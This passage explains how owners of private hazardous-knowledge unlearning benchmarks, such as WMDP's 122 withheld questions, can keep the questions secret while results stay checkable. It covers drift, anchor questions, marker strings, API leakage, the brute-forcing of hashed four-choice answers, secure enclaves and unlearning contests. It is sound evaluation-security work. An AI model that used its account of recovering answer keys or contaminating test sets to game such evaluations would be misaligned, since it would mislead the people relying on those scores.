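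Reference models can measure that drift. The owner keeps the original model and several unlearned versions that nobody tuned on either set, and runs them all on both. Suppose the reference versions average 33% on the public questions and 37% on the private ones. That suggests about four points of drift, so if a new method scores 31% and 38%, only three of its seven points need another explanation. The owner can also train versions for different lengths of time, so that they forget to different degrees, and check whether the new method's two scores follow the same trend as theirs. This takes fairly little compute, since an unlearning run in the TRIAGE experiments took 10 to 15 minutes on three graphics processors. But a reference method can respond to the private questions differently from the method under test. RMU seems sensitive to particular names, so a private set with fewer of those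 names would raise its score more than that of other methods. It is therefore safer to use several kinds of method as references.

Exam boards compare different years' papers by repeating some questions, known as anchors, and an owner who replaces a private set could do the same. If last year's method and this year's do equally well on the anchors but this year's does worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder or cover different ground. Anchors help most when the older model is no longer available, as with a company's withdrawn product, since anyone can still run an open model such as Zephyr-7B on the whole new set. But anchors stay in use longer than other questions, so teams have more chances to adapt to them. Once that happens, the comparison is misleading because the anchors look easier, relative to the rest, than they are for an untouched model.

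Regfully renewing the questions deals with old knowledge and worn-out questions, but every new edition introduces drift. The ImageNet results suggest that this drift could easily be larger than the overfitting the owner hopes to detect. An owner who renews the questions every year therefore has to pay for running the reference models on both the old and new editions, as well as for writing and checking the questions. Older reference models may also never have learned the newer facts, and would then score near chance on them from the start. The owner would then need newer reference models, and would have to run them on the old questions too to connect the two editions.

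## How can sensitive questions stay closed while results are still checked?

Anyone who owns a set of sensitive questions can score other people's models on it and publish only the totals. This is easier in unlearning research than in most AI testing because the models are usually open, so the owner can download one and run it on a private computer without showing its developer the questions. Readers then have to trust the owner's questions and arithmetic. Several arrangements reduce the need for trust, but they require more resources or expose something else. One of them, publishing coded answers, doesn't work for four-choice questions.

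### Why publish, and why withhold

Li and colleagues argued that private tests held back research on remedies and covered too few routes to harm for a low score to be reassuring. They also withheld 122 questions of their own. The two positions are compatible if an owner publishes whatever seems safe and withholds only the rest, which is roughly what they did.

The best argument for publishing the questions is that outsiders have found faults in the public ones. O'Brien and colleagues discovered that models can guess many of the biology answers from the options alone, and another team found that some of the cybersecurity questions are harmless. Both faults change what a score means. The 122 private questions may have similar faults, but nobody outside the project can check.

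The main argument for withholding sensitive questions is that publication can't be undone. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, warns that a public list of questions and answers on bioterrorism would serve as a reference work. Even without the answers, an attacker could learn where to look from questions that experts picked for being dangerous. But Bricman also thinks that forcing all such testing to be done in private could slow development and erode trust.

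Some questions would do more harm than others if they leaked. Zephyr-7B could already answer many of the private questions before unlearning, so an attacker would learn little from those answers that a free model doesn't already offer. Li and colleagues could probably release some of these questions by now, but they have good reason to be cautious because they can't take a question back once they publish it.

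### Who sees what

The table compares six arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who has the model's weights | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated download | Everyone the owner approves | Anyone, if the model is open | Everything, once approved |
| Encrypted file with a marker string | Everyone with the password | Anyone, if the model is open | Everything, with the password |
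| Evaluator runs the model | The evaluator | The developer and the evaluator | Which model the evaluator scored, if it is open |
| Questions sent to the developer's API | The evaluator and, potentially, the developer | The developer | Very little |
| Secure hardware | The evaluator | The developer | Little, though both participants can check which software ran |
| Published hashes of answers | Everyone, but without the answers | Anyone, if the model is open | The score of any model they can run |

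### Gated files and marker strings

With a gated download, the owner approves each person who requests the questions, usually after checking their identity and getting a promise not to share the file. Approved researchers can rerun every result and look for faulty questions, so gating keeps most of the benefits of publication. But the owner loses control of each copy, so gating suits questions that would do limited harm if they leaked. Any team that tunes on the questions can also no longer use them as a held-out set.

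Encryption and marker strings mainly guard against accidental training. A web crawler can't read an encrypted file. A marker is a unique random string that the owner puts in the file so that developers can find and remove any training document that contains it. A tester can also give a model the first half of the string and see whether it produces the rest. A model that does so has almost certainly seen the file, but one that fails may have seen it too. The tester should use the model as it was before unlearning, because unlearning could disrupt its memory of the string.

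Both protections can fail when questions are copied elsewhere. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *TRUCE* that a password keeps crawlers out of one folder but doesn't guarantee that there are no other copies online. Someone who pastes a question into a forum will probably leave out the marker. Many owners also post the password next to the file, which stops crawlers and can protect the measurement, but doesn't keep dangerous material from an attacker.

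### Running an open model on the owner's computer

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, call private testing "trivial" when the weights are open, because the evaluator can simply download them. For an unlearning test, the owner of the questions could do it like this:

1. Download the original and unlearned models, and publish a hash of each file. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same code and any change gives a different one, so others can confirm which model the owner used.
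2. Disconnect the computer from the internet and score both models on the public and private questions, using the same software.
3. Publish the totals for both sets.

Outsiders can repeat the public part of the test. If they get the same score as the owner, the owner probably had the right model and working software. A matching public score doesn't verify the private one, since the answer key for the private questions may contain errors. As Rajore and colleagues note, everyone has to trust the dataset's owner to carry out the evaluation correctly.

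With the weights, the owner can also run the standard WMDP procedure, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. A service that returns only text doesn't provide those probabilities. The owner can run Deeb and Roger's retraining test too, using private facts.

The arrangement does not work if a company wants to keep its weights secret. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) gives two reasons a company might: the most advanced commercial models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and governments and companies increasingly treat stolen weights as a national security risk. The company and the question owner could both send their files to a neutral third party, but both would have to trust it. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading company's unencrypted weights so that a benchmark could stay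 secret.

### Sending the questions to the developer

Most outside testers of a closed model send their questions to the developer's API, the service that lets other programs use the model, so the developer's servers receive each question in plain text. A contract can forbid the developer to store the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that such promises have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential at Google.

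Without such a contract, leaks are common. Rajore and colleagues cite a review of published evaluations in which 42% of the papers may have exposed test data to the developer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The review estimates that about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks leaked this way. Even a well-meaning developer can train on leaked questions, because they are hard to pick out from ordinary user traffic.

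An API test also measures the whole service, which may include a filter in front of the model. A low score could then come from the filter while the weights still hold all the knowledge. The test is a reasonable measure of what a user can get out of the service, but it is poor evidence of unlearning and doesn't show what a thief could do with stolen weights.

### Why hashed answers fail on four-choice questions

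Bricman proposes publishing the questions openly but replacing each answer with its hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the answer, but anyone who already has the answer can hash it and see whether the two codes match. Websites check passwords in a similar way. Bricman's protocol has four steps:

1. Experts write questions and answers. They hash each answer together with its question, so that an attacker can't reuse a table of hashed answers from one question to the next.
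2. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions. The experts answer the ones they can and hash those answers too.
3. The auditor discards any question that too few experts answered or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashes.

The auditor can check that the experts agree without ever reading an answer, and anyone can then score a model without asking permission.

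With four-choice questions, though, an attacker can hash each option until one matches the hash of the correct answer. This takes 2.25 attempts per question on average, because the fourth option must be right if the first three fail. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash function that takes about a minute per answer on one core of an ordinary processor. At that speed, an attacker could find the answers to 122 questions in about four and a half hours, and to all 3,668 in WMDP in less than six days.

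Making the function slower doesn't solve the problem, because honest testers have to use it too. They need one hash per question for each model, while an attacker needs 2.25 per question on average. To make the attack on 122 questions last a year, the owner would need a function that takes about 32 hours per hash, and scoring a single model would then take more than five months. Honest testers would also learn answers by accident, because every match reveals a correct option. After scoring a few models that choose different letters, they would have most of the answer key.

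Guessing is hard only if there are many plausible answers, so Bricman recommends questions with obscure but unambiguous answers, such as the standard name of a chemical. Removing the answer options isn't always enough. If the bakery asked "Which spice goes in last?", someone with a list of 50 spices would find the answer within an hour.

The owner could also hash several answers together. Twenty questions with four choices each have about 1.1 trillion possible answer combinations, and one core testing one combination per minute would need two million years to try them all. But the hash would match only if a model got all twenty right, so it couldn't distinguish a model that scores 30% from one that scores 90%.

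Even with open-ended questions, hashing works poorly for scoring unlearning. A single wrong character changes the hash completely, so a damaged model that misspells the right answer would seem to have forgotten it. The original model also makes the answers easier to guess. A question can be used to test forgetting only if the original model could answer it at least sometimes, so if that model is public, an attacker can ask it for a hundred answers and hash them all in under two hours.

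Bricman recognises this attack and argues that cracking the hashes only has to be less attractive than looking for the knowledge elsewhere, and that a model which finds the answer in a few tries already knew it to some extent. But an attacker who can't judge the model's guesses would still learn from the hash which one is right. The questions also remain public, so the method can't be used where a question would be dangerous even without its answer.

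### Secure hardware that hides both sides

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer in which the processor encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the machine can't read it. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses a key derived from them to sign a hash of the software it is running, and this signed statement, called an attestation, lets distant users check what will happen to their data. Trask and colleagues use an enclave to test a closed model on private questions:

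1. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
2. Both sides request the attestation and compare it with the software they expect.
3. They submit their code and approve each other's. Either side can black out parts of its code if those parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
4. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted, into the enclave.
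5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a small trial of the idea in 2024. Staff from the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the software used in the trial, acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not protect anyone's real secrets.

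In August 2026, Isaac and colleagues announced that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and some concerned chemical and biological hazards. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined, the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

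The evaluators still had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against its users, but here the cloud company was also the model's developer. Trask and colleagues list further weaknesses:

- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.
- AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code that ran the model, because rewriting it with open-source parts would have taken too much work.
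- Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly to confirm its hash.

AVERI knew that it couldn't inspect all the code and went ahead with the pilot anyway. The pilot therefore shows that organisations will use an enclave for real secrets, but not that the evaluator no longer needs to trust the developer. Using an independent cloud company would remove part of that problem. The technical report gives no scores, so outsiders learned nothing about how the model performed.

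Enclaves add little computing time. When Rajore and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B, each example took 0.0535 seconds in secure mode and 0.0530 seconds without it. They also tried a purely cryptographic method, in which the two owners' computers exchange encrypted data, so neither owner has to trust a hardware manufacturer. It took 12.3 seconds and about 39 gigabytes of traffic per example. At that rate, the 122 private questions would take 25 minutes and 4.7 terabytes, which is feasible for an occasional test of a small model. The method requires both sides to know the model's architecture, and its most efficient version assumes that both follow the protocol.

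The 2026 pilot used a single graphics chip, but the largest models need many, and the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips might reveal information about a model. For unlearning, enclaves would mainly help a company that wants to show its closed model has lost hazardous knowledge. An evaluator could also run a retraining test in an enclave if the company approved the code, but the published pilots used only ordinary prompts.

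### Contests that ran the teams' code

Two open contests scored unlearning methods by running the methods themselves instead of accepting finished models. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) explain that an unlearning method needs the texts it is supposed to remove, but a team given the hidden forget set could have cheated by training a fresh model on only the documents to be kept. So the teams developed their methods on public forget and retain sets and submitted code, which the organisers ran on private sets.

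The organisers first trained two small OLMo models to memorise invented stories, invented biographies and real biographies from Wikipedia, 1,387 documents in all. Each team could submit up to five versions of its code. The organisers discarded runs that took too long, and versions of the larger model that lost more than a quarter of their original MMLU accuracy. The MMLU rule decided the contest, because one disqualified team had a final score of 0.711, just above the winner's 0.706, but its model's MMLU accuracy had fallen to 27.5%, close to guessing.

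The owner of a hazard benchmark could use the same design to keep the questions and the most dangerous source papers private. This would also test whether a method works on a forget corpus that its developers have never seen, with settings they chose on public material. But the owner would have to run strangers' code, which could copy out the private data unless the computer is isolated. Bugs are also harder to fix remotely. One team's code stopped early on the larger model and scored badly, but a corrected version came third on the smaller one.

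The SemEval contest didn't fully protect its private data. The organisers ranked each team by the best of its submissions on that data, so the winning scores are probably a little too good. They also released the models before the contest, and those models had probably memorised the private documents along with the public ones. A determined team could have tried to extract the private documents from the models.

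A hidden test set doesn't make up for an incomplete measure of forgetting. The team that came second in SemEval-2025 Task 4 scored 0.944 out of 1 on the memorisation tests but only 0.048 on a test of whether an attacker could still tell which documents the model had trained on. The team's own paper, *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), argues that measures like these are not enough to show that unlearning worked.

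Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, report on the earlier contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, which drew 1,121 teams and 1,923 submissions. Teams were given a model that guesses people's ages from photos and had to make it forget some of those people. Scoring involved running each method 512 times and comparing the results with those of models retrained without the forgotten people's photos. Methods had to finish in about a fifth of the time that retraining would take.

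Triantafillou and colleagues could not reproduce the fifth-placed entry. When they tried the other leading methods on a second set of images, with little or no new tuning, only some still beat older methods. They note that the teams had spent the contest improving their scores on one measure, while the developers of the older methods may have had other goals. An owner who hosts a contest on hazardous knowledge should therefore publish the winning code so that others can try it on different material.

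### What harmless stand-ins let others reproduce

Li and colleagues' economics, law and physics benchmarks avoid the conflict between secrecy and checking, because their questions don't need to be hidden. A team can publish the whole experiment, including the forget corpus, how it split the questions, and every answer the model gave. Others can then check how the team chose its settings, score the same held-out questions, and retrain the model to see whether it regains its knowledge of physics.

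Harmless benchmarks can also support a private result. The owner of a sensitive set could run a method on both physics and virology with the same software and publish everything about the physics run. If outsiders reproduce the physics scores, they have some reason to trust the virology score.

Evaluators can't assume that an unlearning method works equally well on physics and on hazardous knowledge. Textbook physics appears in thousands of documents, while a sensitive laboratory detail may appear in only one or two papers, and this could affect how easily a method removes each. The physics questions also come from MMLU, so an evaluator who tests unlearning on physics should leave them out of the score for general ability, or successful unlearning would look like damage to the model's other abilities.

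Real textbook subjects are probably a better stand-in for hazardous knowledge than invented facts. Invented facts are even easier to share, but Deeb and Roger's results on invented birthdays suggest that they are also easier to remove from a model.

### Legal limits and tiers of access

The two sets of US export rules that Li and colleagues checked before publication also affect who can receive a private question set. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military goods and technical data, and the Export Administration Regulations cover many products and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Both largely exempt information that is already public. Giving controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export under either set of rules, even inside the United States.

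A private question set can be legally harder to share than a public one. An American owner who wants a British institute to rerun a test may need a licence to send the institute the questions. A lawyer would have to decide whether a particular multiple-choice question counts as controlled information.

Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned version of a model and giving approved virologists and security researchers the original. The owner of a set of questions could similarly publish the harmless ones, lend moderately sensitive ones to approved researchers, and keep the most dangerous ones on a computer to which others can only submit models. If those models are closed, an enclave could help.

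*CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. They will study technical methods for testing AI systems when the model, data or benchmark has to stay confidential, for example for national security reasons. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, but the agreement does not set rules on who may hold hazardous questions.

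### What a report on a private set can disclose

The owner of a private question set can reveal a lot about it without revealing any of the questions. The table uses invented figures to show what the bakery might publish about a set of 600 private questions.

| Disclosure | The bakery's entry | What readers can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions by topic | 300 on bread, 200 on cakes, 100 on pastry | Whether the topic mix explains a gap with the public score |
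| Writing procedure | Three bakers wrote them from recipes outside the forget corpus, and two others checked them | How independent the questions are of the method |
| Original model's score | 64%, give or take 3.8 points | Whether the model had the knowledge to begin with |
| Unlearned model's score | 31%, give or take 3.7 points | How much seems to be gone, and how certain that is |
| Score from the options alone | 29% | How far guessing from the wording could raise the score |
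| Number of scorings | 12, for four teams | How far teams could have adapted to the set |
| Hash of the set | Posted on 1 June, before the first scoring | Whether the questions have changed since |
| Second evaluator | Another laboratory ran the same files and got 31% | Whether the owner ran the test correctly |

A list of topics can itself be sensitive, and Li and colleagues write that a public benchmark can't name every area of biology that could be misused. The owner can publish broad headings instead. Scores for each topic are rarely worth publishing for a small set. If the 122 private biology questions were spread evenly over six topics, each score would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

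A dated hash would have been useful for WMDP, which has circulated in two versions. The owner should add a long secret random string to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, if the questions leaked without their answers, an attacker could check guesses at the answer key against the hash. Hashing each question separately, with its own random string, is better still. When a question becomes safe to publish, the owner can release it with its string and prove that it was in the original set.

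A second evaluator should rerun the test with the same weights and questions. The two scores should be almost identical, and a difference would point to a mistake. Neither the rerun nor a hash shows that the questions are good, so the evaluator should also check their quality, for example by reading a random sample and reporting how many have wrong answers, test harmless knowledge or repeat a fact from the forget corpus. If the questions can't leave the owner's office, the evaluator could read them there.

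Li and colleagues could still publish how many of their 122 private questions cover each topic, a margin of error, and how many times the set has been used for scoring, without revealing the questions themselves.
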